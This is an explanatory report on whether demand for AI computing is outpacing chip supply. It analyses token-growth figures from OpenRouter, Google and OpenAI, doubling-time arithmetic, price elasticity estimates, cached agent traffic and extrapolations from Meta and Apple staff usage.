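# Is demand for AI computing outpacing supply? The evidence from token growth and task length

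## What compute demand, supply and shortage mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need computing power, or compute, to build their models and run them for users. This power comes from specialised chips in data centres. Both the use of AI and the stock of chips have recently grown several-fold a year. It is hard to tell which is growing faster, because companies sometimes publish how much AI they serve but almost never how much more their customers would have used. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) concluded that demand appears to be growing faster than supply, though Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls its estimates highly uncertain.

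AI developers use much the same chips for research and for serving customers, so forecasts of AI progress depend on whether demand is outpacing supply. Running finished models took about two thirds of all AI compute by August 2026, up from one third in 2023, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). When customers want more compute than a developer can supply, the developer must either give up revenue to keep chips for experiments or slow the experiments to serve customers. A shortage would also slow the spread of AI through the economy. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, expects that compute would go first to the most valuable uses, and that smaller firms and experimental projects would struggle to get access.

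The dispute over whether the industry is building too many data centres depends on the same point. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites a figure of roughly $750 billion for capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2026, nearly all of it for AI. MacCarthy accepts that data centres are in short supply today but argues that the shortage will end because investors will fund more capacity than customers will pay for, as they did with railways and internet lines, and prices will collapse. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told a conference in April 2026 that the shortage contradicts talk of a bubble, according to *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

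These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Galabov was describing 2026 and MacCarthy is predicting what happens once the buildings and chips now on order come into service. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* quotes the head of the chipmaker TSMC as saying that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so capacity ordered during a real shortage can arrive after demand has slowed. Not every sign of trouble in the building boom suggests a glut. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, lists construction delays and bottlenecks in power and permits among the causes of renewed worry about an overheating market. Such delays hold back capacity, which makes a shortage worse in the short run.

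### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. Tokens are the usual unit of AI usage, and developers who connect their software to a model generally pay by the token. Input tokens are what the model reads in a request, including the question and any accompanying documents and earlier conversation. Output tokens are what the model writes in reply. Input usually far exceeds output. Epoch AI, using data from 100 trillion tokens of real traffic, puts the average request at around 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

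AI chips can process all the input tokens of a request in parallel, but they must produce the output one token at a time. For each new token, the model has to take into account all the tokens before it, and the number of those tokens is the context length.

Training creates a model: computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's output improves. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. A developer decides how much compute to use for training, but how much it needs for inference depends on its users. The token counts that companies publish mostly measure inference.

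An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the result of each step before taking the next. Asking a chatbot a question takes one request, but an agent repairing a piece of software sends a long series of them, most of which include the history of the work so far. Providers store the processed form of that history and reuse it so that they don't have to process it again each time. The reused tokens are called cached tokens, and they cost much less than new ones.

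Much of the public evidence on token growth comes from OpenRouter, the best-known model router. A model router is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter (2026) said in May that it served more than 8 million developers and offered over 400 models. Because it publishes its traffic data, outsiders can follow usage there week by week, which they cannot do for most of the large AI companies.

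### Tokens served, tokens wanted and computing used

Writers on the subject often confuse three quantities that can grow at very different rates. Tokens served are the tokens that models processed. Tokens wanted are those that users would consume at the current price if every request went through. Computing used is the work that the chips do, which an engineer might measure in arithmetic operations, data moved from memory or hours of chip time.

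The words "at the current price" matter because a statement about how many tokens people want means little without a price. Between 27 July and 14 August 2026, OpenAI heavily discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, and left a third, Sol, at its list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 1.1-fold for Sol. Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other companies' models, so total demand rose by much less than those multiples.

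Token counts are only a loose guide to computing used, because large models do more arithmetic per token than small ones and long contexts add further work. Epoch AI modelled a fixed stock of Nvidia chips serving the same model and found that raising the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a sixteen-fold increase, cut output tokens per second about forty-fold. Inference capacity, the tokens per second that existing chips could produce, therefore has a definite value only for a given model and context length. Caching, by contrast, reduces the arithmetic needed per token. More than 85% of the tokens that agents process through OpenRouter are cached, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported by Inc. Russia (2026). Counting cached and new tokens equally will overstate the growth in arithmetic, though the stored text still takes up scarce memory.

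Business news often uses "demand" in yet another sense, to mean orders for chips or applications for electricity. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that Nvidia has indicated production could fall about $100 billion short of what its customers need in 2027. Such figures can count the same need more than once. MacCarthy describes "phantom" data centres, which exist because developers file the same power request with several utilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers may be relying on the same orders from the same few AI companies. According to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, he also said that supply still lags behind current demand. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, argues that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. Announcements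 of new supply call for similar caution, because only installed chips can serve tokens.

### Why token counts miss unmet demand

A provider cannot serve more tokens than its chips can produce. For a given price, model and typical request, it serves as many tokens as users want, up to that capacity.

Suppose a provider can serve 100 trillion tokens a month. In January its users want 80 trillion and get them all. By June they want 160 trillion and get 100 trillion. Demand has doubled, but the number of tokens served has risen by only a quarter. By December demand has doubled again, to 320 trillion, while the provider has raised its capacity to 120 trillion. The number of tokens served rises by a fifth, the same as capacity. Once there is a shortage, then, a token count measures supply. If the count keeps growing faster than the stock of chips, the provider had spare capacity at the start, has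 given more of its chips to inference, or has found ways to produce each token with less computing.

A compute shortage is a state in which users want more computing at current prices than providers can supply. Apollo names two immediate responses, higher prices and rationing. If prices are free to rise, they do so until some users give up, and the shortage shows up as high prices rather than a queue. But many people pay a flat monthly subscription. The provider can't charge them more at busy times, so it limits how much they may use, slows the service or stops taking new customers. Anthropic began to throttle access at busy times in March 2026, and in April GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, closed its programming assistant to new subscribers, according to Hindustan Times. A shortage can also come and go within a day, with users hitting limits in the afternoon while chips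 stand idle at night, and a weekly usage total doesn't show this.

Some unmet demand barely shows up in usage or revenue figures. In March OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other work, so the usage figures don't include the videos people would have gone on to make with it. Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February alone, and Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) judge in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that it would have added more with more compute. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can say how much more.

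### Growth factors and doubling times

Some sources state growth as a yearly multiple and others as the time a quantity takes to double. The growth factor, g, is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in one year, so that 10× a year means ten times as much after twelve months. If the quantity doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times in a year, and therefore

g = 2^(12/d), or, turned round, d = 12 / log₂ g.

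A quantity that grows 10× a year doubles about 3.32 times in twelve months (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32), or once every 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 1.71 times a year, so it grows about 3.3× a year (2^1.71 ≈ 3.3).

| Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 10× a year | 3.6 months |
| 3.4× a year | 6.8 months |
| 3.3× a year | 7 months |
| 2.5× a year | 9.1 months |

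Doubling times make large differences in growth look small. Halving the doubling time squares the annual growth factor, so a trend that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows nearly 11×.

The formula assumes steady growth, so it gives absurd results when applied to a short burst. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 6.4 trillion to 13 trillion tokens a week in about five weeks of early 2026, a factor of 2.03. A year holds 10.4 such periods, and 2.03 to the power 10.4 is roughly 1,600. This figure should not be read as a forecast, and it depends heavily on the exact length of the burst, since the same rise over six weeks annualises to about 460-fold. Over the six months to late May, which include the burst, OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens. That annualises to 25-fold, which is still very fast.

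Annualising growth from a short window compounds it many times over, including the effects of one-off events such as a popular launch, a free trial or a price cut like the one on Luna. People are also more likely to comment on a window when growth in it was unusually steep. Measuring growth over a full year smooths out much of this, but it also hides any recent change of pace.

Daily growth rates are even easier to misread. PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead* (2026) reported a February 2026 post in which Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. At 1% a day the gap would be 38 times as large after a year, and at 5% a day more than 50 million times. Kilpatrick was also describing the gap, which can grow at a very different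 rate from demand. If supply stays at 100 and demand rises from 101 to 102, demand has grown by about 1% but the gap has doubled. The remark is good evidence that someone well placed at Google felt short of compute that month, but it isn't evidence of a yearly growth rate.

### Proxies for demand and supply

Nobody can observe how many tokens users want, so researchers use proxies, which are quantities they can measure and expect to move with demand. How well a proxy works depends on what else affects it. According to the notes on OpenRouter's public charts, the counts in *AI Model Rankings* (2026) combine input and output tokens, exclude requests that users keep private, and cover only traffic through OpenRouter. They don't measure users, requests or spending. A developer who switches to OpenRouter from a direct contract with a model company raises OpenRouter's total without using any more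 AI.

The available proxies for demand are token counts from routers, large providers such as Google, and companies whose staff use AI heavily, along with estimates of the computing each request uses. A less direct proxy is the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which is measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Task length is relevant to compute demand only if longer tasks use more compute. For supply, analysts estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold and how many tokens those chips can produce. Chip rental prices, usage limits and outages are evidence about the balance between demand and supply. They can reveal a shortage that token counts miss, but they are poor measures of its size, and an outage may have nothing to do with capacity.

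## Token growth on model routers

OpenRouter lets developers use models from many companies with one account and the same code. The developer names a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs it. Often several companies run the same model, because many models are open-weight, meaning that their makers publish the trained numbers and anyone with enough chips can run them. OpenRouter can pick a cheap or fast provider. It takes a fee of 5% to 5.5% of what customers spend, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

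Every request passes through OpenRouter's systems, so the company can log when the request arrived, which model and provider handled it, how many input and output tokens it used, how long the reply took and whether the model called a tool. *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025) describes how software makers can also label their requests so that OpenRouter credits the tokens to their product. Customers who let the company use their requests in its public rankings get a 1% discount.

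Journalists use the resulting charts to compare American and Chinese models, and investors use them to judge whether demand is holding up. *Jevons or Bust*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responded to worries about flat usage in September by noting that usage had also been flat in April, June and August, and had jumped to a new high after each pause. a16z owns part of OpenRouter, as does Menlo Ventures, whose own figures are also widely quoted.

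### From half a trillion to 164 trillion tokens a week

OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week in late September 2026, according to Peter Walker, the company's head of insights, writing in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. In mid-2025 it was processing about 100 trillion tokens a year, or 1.9 trillion a week, according to Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026). OpenRouter reported in its funding announcement that weekly volume had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in the six months to late May 2026. In August, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) reported processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day.

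| Window | Tokens a week (trillions) | Growth in the window | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to late September 2026 | 0.5 to 164 | 328× | about 30× |
| Mid-2025 to late May 2026 (about a year) | 1.9 to 25 | 13× | about 13× |
| Late November 2025 to late May 2026 | 5 to 25 | 5× | 25× |
| Late May to late September 2026 | 25 to 164 | 6.6× | about 280× |

The last row covers only four months, so its annual factor means little. The second row agrees with other counts. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which uses the data behind the public charts, reports that tokens grew 11.1-fold in the year to April 2026. OpenRouter claims at least tenfold growth in every year since its founding in 2023. Token use on the platform therefore grew roughly 10× to 15× a year until the spring of 2026. Growth then sped up, which raised the average for the sixteen months from mid-2025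 to late September 2026 to 28× a year.

The company's round numbers are less precise than they look. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a post on a16z's site, reported more than a trillion tokens on every day of one week in late November 2025. That is at least 7 trillion for the week, while the funding announcement implies 5 trillion. Starting from 7 trillion, growth to late May was 3.6-fold, which annualises to 13× instead of 25×. The May figure of 25 trillion is also doubtful. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* gives OpenRouter's total as 47.1 trillion for the week ending 15 June and 44.6 trillion for the week before. Traffic is unlikely to have risen by nearly 80% in less than two weeks, so either the 25 trillion was already out of date when the company announced it or the two counts cover different traffic. If the true figure for late May was nearer 40 trillion, traffic grew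 about 21-fold over the preceding year and about fourfold over the summer.

### Longer requests, reasoning models and agents

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and a16z, gives the fullest account of the usage behind these totals. The study draws on logs of billions of requests containing more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers had no access to the text, so to learn what people used the models for, they relied on labels from a classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of traffic and that reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt.

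The average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and the average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Epoch AI's typical request has 800 output tokens, twice the late-2025 average. Programming accounted for most of the increase in input, since a request about code routinely has more than 20,000 input tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues put programming at 11% of tokens in early 2025 and over 50% by November, but the earlier figure is less reliable because consistent labels began only in May.

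Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, handled almost no tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end. This share counts all the tokens that passed through these models, including the input, not just the intermediate steps. The study's main sign of agent use was the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool. That share climbed through the year, with a spike in May that came largely from one big account. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said in a talk covered in SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* that by mid-2026, 46% of replies from one leading family of models ended in a tool call.

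Total tokens equal the number of requests multiplied by their average length, so token growth can be split between the two. Average input length quadrupled in a little under two years, which means it slightly more than doubled each year. If total tokens grew at least tenfold a year over the same period, the number of requests must have grown nearly fivefold a year. The increase in requests therefore contributed more to token growth than the increase in length did. Length accounts for a larger share of the growth in computing, because each token takes more work to process in a long context.

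### How usage responds to price

Rising usage at falling prices could mean that people want more AI, or only that they buy more when it is cheaper. Two studies of OpenRouter data give very different estimates of the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared price and usage across models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more tokens. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so a comparison across models hides much of the effect of price.

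Demirer and colleagues, economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, avoided this by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model at different prices. They collected OpenRouter's public pages day by day and estimated, in simplified form,

log Q = β log P + controls + fixed effects

Here Q is the number of tokens that one company served with one model on one day, and P is the price the company charged per input token. The controls are the company's speed, its delay before the first token and the longest context it accepts. The fixed effects remove the influence of anything constant about a company's version of a model, and of anything that affected the model at every company on a given day, such as a burst of publicity. The coefficient β is the price elasticity, the percentage change in usage that goes with a 1% change in price.

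They estimated β from 32,539 observations. The estimate was −0.55 when they compared all models on the same day, and −1.08 when they also allowed for differences between models. Their preferred estimate, with the full set of fixed effects, was −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to −0.7.

If demand responds to price with an elasticity stronger than −1, a price cut raises total spending, and a technology that becomes more efficient can end up using more resources than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. The estimate of −1.11 is slightly stronger than −1, but Demirer and colleagues do not read it as evidence for the paradox. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other sellers of the same model. OpenRouter's routing software also favours cheaper sellers, so some of the response comes from the software and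 not from customers' decisions. Neither effect adds to total demand, so total demand must respond to price less than any one seller's sales do. OpenAI's discounts of summer 2026 fit this account, since most of the share its models gained came from other companies.

The estimate covers only short-run changes. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that lower prices may raise usage far more over several years, as firms find new uses for the models. The estimate also excludes closed models such as Anthropic's, whose prices barely differ between sellers.

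In a shortage, rationing would be more likely if demand responded only weakly to price. If the short-run elasticity of total demand were −0.5, providers able to serve only half of what customers wanted would have to quadruple their prices to reduce demand to what they could supply. If it were −1, they would only have to double them.

### OpenRouter's share of the market

Menlo Ventures put OpenRouter's volume in May 2026 at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). It estimated that this was 15–30% of Google's volume and 20–40% of OpenAI's. The estimate for Google is too high. Google has reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or 38.4 quadrillion a year, which makes OpenRouter's volume about 4% of Google's.

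Clark's estimate was lower still, at roughly 1% of the world's inference when OpenRouter was handling 28 trillion tokens a week, almost exactly the volume in Menlo's comparison. The 1% is a guess, because nobody has a reliable world total, but it is compatible with Google's figure.

OpenRouter's share of the market has probably risen since then. Its late-September volume equals about 8.5 quadrillion tokens a year, nearly six times Menlo's figure for May. Unless the rest of the market also grew nearly sixfold in those four months, OpenRouter's growth over the summer overstates the market's growth.

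OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, with a lean towards young companies and programming. In their data on firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. Such firms have little need for a router. Aubakirova and colleagues say they could not observe corporate use, models that organisations run on their own machines, or companies' closed internal systems. Lisk (2026) estimated demand for different kinds of model from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, but had to assume a size for the rest of the market because OpenRouter is only one of many channels.

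### New customers and free models

Between mid-2025 and May 2026, the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 2.5 million to 8 million. The totals don't show how many of the new developers had switched from buying directly from model providers. Menlo's token and developer figures imply that tokens per developer rose about 4.7-fold in a year, so new accounts cannot explain all the growth in tokens.

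Walker's figures for established customers are more useful, because they follow the same companies over time. By the autumn of 2026, token use had grown 18-fold among AI-focused startups that had already spent at least $100 on the platform in September 2025, and 5.1-fold among large organisations. Token use across the whole platform grew at least 23-fold in the ten months from late November. New customers therefore accounted for a good part of the overall growth, though existing customers' use was also rising very quickly. Even the figures for established customers may somewhat overstate growth in demand, since a company that likes the service can move more of its existing work there.

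Free and discounted models also distort the counts. Model companies sometimes use OpenRouter to test unreleased models under invented names, or give a new model away for some weeks. xAI did this with a coding model in 2025, and its releases that year accounted for about 60% of all code-writing tokens on the platform at one point, according to a16z. Free tokens still use chips, so they belong in a measure of computing used, but they are poor evidence of what people would buy at the normal price. However, OpenRouter found that nearly a third of the users who tried OpenAI's discounted models in summer 2026 kept using them.

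Promotions seem to have affected the ranking of models more than the total number of tokens. Demirer and colleagues marked major releases on a chart of all OpenRouter tokens in 2025, and only the release of the xAI coding model coincided with an unusual jump.

### The shift to cheap open-weight models

In April 2025, Chinese companies' models handled about 15% of the tokens in OpenRouter's public charts. A year later, by Codesota's count, they handled 52%, and their token volume had grown 39-fold. Most of these models are open-weight and cheap. Anthropic's models, which are among the most expensive, accounted for 12% of tokens and 46% of spending in the spring of 2026. By September, Walker reports, open-weight models from all countries accounted for about 60% of tokens and 26% of spending. Chinese models handled roughly two thirds of those open-weight tokens.

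Part of this is specific to OpenRouter. It first became popular mainly as a gateway to open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter*, so it attracts the customers most willing to switch to them. Its growth may be weak evidence about companies that buy from Anthropic or OpenAI under contract.

The shift also means that a million tokens in 2026 probably represents less computing than a million did in 2025, because cheap models usually need less computing per token. Open-weight models also tend to use more tokens for the same job than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do, according to Assodigitale's *OpenRouter* (2026). A customer who moves a task from an expensive model to a cheap one can therefore raise the token count without getting more work done, and may well use less computing.

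### Agents and cached tokens

According to Walker, agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. The company can't see who or what is behind a request, so it classifies API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to identify itself. It scores each key on seven signals, including how often the model calls tools and how long the gaps between requests are, and labels the key agentic, human or mixed. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that from February to August agent tokens grew 14-fold, human tokens 2.8-fold and mixed tokens 4.7-fold. By late September agents used about 131 trillion tokens a week and people 18 trillion, which leaves about 15 trillion for mixed keys.

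Human use grew 2.8-fold in six and a half months, a rate of close to 7× a year. But agents supplied most of the growth in 2026, and most of their tokens are cached. Estimates of the cached share range from nearly 70% (Assodigitale) to more than 85% (a16z). The share is rising. Walker writes that newly launched models cached 88% of their agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 55% for models launched in the spring of 2025.

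As a rough estimate, if 85% of agent tokens in late September came from the cache, and no other tokens did, about 53 trillion of the week's 164 trillion tokens were new. That is 27 times the weekly 1.9 trillion of mid-2025, sixteen months earlier, or growth of about 12× a year, compared with 28× for the raw count. If the cached share was 70%, growth was about 15× a year. The calculation ignores caching in mid-2025, which makes these growth rates too low, and caching in people's chats, which makes them too high. New tokens have probably grown more than tenfold a year, about half the annual growth factor of the raw count.

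### Falling revenue per token

The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per million tokens fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026. Cuts to the list prices of the models people were using in 2025 explain little of this drop. Demirer and colleagues found that the usage-weighted average list price of input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025, because users kept moving to better models as older ones became cheaper. Their data did not include discounts for cached tokens. Walker attributes the later fall to more capable cheap models, more caching, and inexpensive new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

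Multiplying price by volume gives total spending of about $385,000 a week in January 2025 and $23 million a week in late September 2026, a 60-fold rise, or about 11× a year. This growth rate is close to the estimate for new tokens, but the two are not independent, because caching lowers both.

An outside estimate of the company's revenue is harder to use because its figures are inconsistent. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, written for the research firm Sacra, Asplund estimates that token volume nearly tripled between March and the summer of 2026 while revenue per token fell by about 60%, which implies that revenue rose by about a fifth. But the same article also says revenue grew 29% a month for four months, which would be a 2.8-fold rise.

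Spending is also an imperfect measure of demand for computing. If a provider halves its price because it has learned to serve the same model with half the chips, spending and computing fall together, but if it halves the price only to win customers from a rival, spending falls while computing stays the same. Among the established customers in Walker's data, the startups' spending grew 5.1-fold while their token use grew 18-fold, and the large organisations' spending grew 2.4-fold while their token use grew 5.1-fold.

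## Token counts from large providers and heavy users

Google and OpenAI process far more tokens than OpenRouter but publish less data about them, usually one round number in a speech or an earnings call. Some figures have also emerged on how many tokens employees of large technology companies use. Epoch AI has scaled up two of these figures to estimate how many tokens the world's programmers might want.

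### Google's monthly totals

Google counts the tokens its models process in its own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot, and for outside developers. The total rose from 9.7 trillion a month in spring 2024 to about 480 trillion a year later. In October 2025 the company reported 1.3 quadrillion. According to Chrome Unboxed, a website that covers Google's products, this was more than 20 times the figure a year earlier, so the total in autumn 2024 was at most about 65 trillion. By May 2026 the total had passed 3.2 quadrillion, according to *I/O 2026* by Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026).

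| Window | Tokens a month (trillions) | Growth in the window | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2024 | 9.7 to 65 | 6.7× | about 96× |
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 65 to 480 | 7.4× | about 31× |
| April to September 2025 | 480 to 1,300 | 2.7× | about 11× |
| September 2025 to May 2026 | 1,300 to 3,200 | 2.5× | about 4× |

The months in the table are approximate, and the annual growth factors are sensitive to them. If the last window was seven months instead of eight, its annual growth factor was 4.7×. But shifting the dates by a month does not remove the slowdown. Google's total grew 49-fold in the year to spring 2025 and 6.7-fold in the following year, which Google rounds to 7×.

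Epoch AI wrote in the same month as Pichai's speech that Google's tokens had been growing by around 10× a year. That is the right order of magnitude, since it falls between the two-year average of 18× and the latest year's 6.7×, but it is too high for recent growth. The error compounds over time. Over two years, a quantity grows 100-fold at 10× a year, 45-fold at 6.7× and 16-fold at 4×.

Some slowdown was inevitable, because adding AI summaries to a search engine that billions of people already used was a one-time source of growth. By May 2026 the summaries had 2.5 billion monthly users. In the year to May, the Gemini app's daily requests rose more than sevenfold while its monthly users rose from 400 million to just over 900 million, so the average user was making about three times as many requests.

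Google may also have been short of chips. Pichai (2026) told investors in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still "supply constrained", so the fall from 11× to 4× is weak evidence that demand slowed.

### Tokens sold through APIs

An API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. API token counts leave out free search summaries and chatbots, so they are a closer measure of what customers will pay for.

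Google's API handled 7 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2025, according to the transcript of parent company Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). That rose to 16 billion by the following spring, 22 billion in July and nearly 32 billion in late October 2026. Pichai said the October 2026 figure was more than four times the level of a year earlier, in a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Dividing the two figures gives 4.6×. API traffic rose 40% in the latest quarter, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), a rate that compounds to 3.8× a year. API traffic has grown more steadily than the overall total, rising 2.3-fold in the six months to spring 2026 and twofold in the next six.

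API traffic made up about a quarter of Google's total in autumn 2025 and again in May 2026, when it reached 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 830 trillion a month. If the share was the same in October 2026, Google's total had reached about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month. This extrapolation would mean the total was still growing about 4× a year.

Google's newest figure covers one model. NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* (2026) reports that Neon, launched on 18 November, processed more than 100 trillion API tokens in about two weeks. That is 4 to 5 billion a minute, or roughly a seventh of October's API traffic. Some of this usage will have come from developers who switched from older Gemini models, so it cannot simply be added to the October figure.

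OpenAI (2025) reported API traffic of 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference on 6 October 2025. On 31 March 2026 it reported more than 15 billion, almost level with Google's API at the time. A 2.5-fold rise over those 176 days equals growth of 6.7× a year. Counting October to March as five months gives 9× instead. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since annual growth would be 8× if the October figure was really 5.5 billion and 5.7× if it was 6.5 billion.

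Growth in OpenAI's API traffic sped up over the winter. Over the two years to October 2025, traffic had grown more slowly, by roughly 4.5× to 5.5× a year. The range depends on the starting figure for 2023. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded 200 million tokens a minute from the conference speech, while other accounts imply 300 million. Traffic might have risen further with more chips. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying the company was giving up projects for lack of compute.

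The two largest published API counts grew about 4× to 8× a year, while OpenRouter's grew 13× in the year to May 2026. Google and OpenAI started from much larger totals, so their figures are a better guide to the market as a whole.

### An estimate for the whole world

Exponential View, a technology research newsletter, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI cites this figure, along with growth of around 10× a year, but does not explain how Exponential View calculated it. Any such total has to combine the few published counts with guesses for companies that publish none.

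The published counts cover less than a third of the total of about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Google's 3.2 quadrillion a month comes to 9.6 quadrillion a quarter, and OpenAI's API adds about 2 quadrillion. The other 28 quadrillion would have to come from ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, the Chinese companies and everyone else. That is possible, but outsiders have no good way to check it.

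Tenfold growth in the world's token total in the year to spring 2026 is plausible, but only if companies that do not publish their token counts grew much faster than Google and OpenAI, which do. If the total was 40 quadrillion a quarter in spring 2026 after growing tenfold, it was 4 quadrillion a year earlier, when Google was processing about 1.4 quadrillion. The total excluding Google must then have risen from 2.6 to 30 quadrillion, nearly twelvefold. OpenAI's API did not grow that fast. Anthropic may have, since its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to Hindustan Times.

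### What a single total adds together

The published totals do not separate input tokens from output tokens, which require different amounts of computing. Epoch AI therefore had to assume a ratio to compare Google's traffic with what chips can produce. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second include about 130 million output tokens. At 25 to one, the ratio Epoch AI uses for coding agents, they include 47 million.

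Google's total also counts tokens from a search summary and from an agent's work on a large program equally. Google has strong reasons to make the summaries cheap, because it produces them for billions of people who pay nothing. Pichai said in July that engineering work had cut the cost of answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to the lowest level since launch. A search token therefore probably takes less computing in 2026 than it did in 2025, so the growth of Google's total overstates the growth in work its chips did for Search.

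Providers do not disclose how large their main models are or how tokens are divided among them, so outsiders try to infer size from price. Epoch AI bases its calculations on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that sells for $4 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Even after allowing for a profit margin of about half on GPT-5.5, Epoch AI guesses that it is much larger than Kimi K2.6. Prices across the market vary more widely than that. Google charges $15 per million output tokens for Neon, and OpenAI has charged $1.20 for Luna since the end of July, but a token from either model adds the same amount to a token count.

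Luna's price had been $6 until then. Thubron reports in *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* that OpenAI credited the cut to greater efficiency, including a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its flagship model, Sol. Prices have also been falling across the market. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index on which the price of a million tokens dropped from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. So none of the growth rates above were measured at a constant price.

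Another problem is that adding different companies' counts together counts some tokens more than once. If a programmer at a large firm sends a request to Gemini through OpenRouter, the same tokens appear in OpenRouter's total, in Google's API total and in any figure the firm gives for its own staff. This distorts growth rates less than totals, as long as the overlap stays about the same size.

### Scaling up from Meta and Apple

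Epoch AI also tried to estimate how many tokens programmers might want by assuming that every programmer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at two large technology companies do.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, input and output combined. At a ratio of 25 input tokens to each output token, 2.3 trillion of these were output tokens. That is about 0.9 million output tokens per employee per day, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 million.

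Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI assumes the same ratio of input to output tokens, with 80% of the input cached. On those assumptions, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens and the accompanying input at the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6.

The world had about 30 million software engineers in 2025. In a survey that year by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47% of developers said they used AI daily. Applying that share to all engineers gives 14.1 million daily users. Multiplying that number by the daily figures and dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the following totals per second.

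| Assumed use | Output tokens per person per day | World total (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's average | 1 million | 0.16 billion |
| Apple's limit, Opus 4.7 prices | 5 million | 0.8 billion |
| Apple's limit, Kimi K2.6 prices | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

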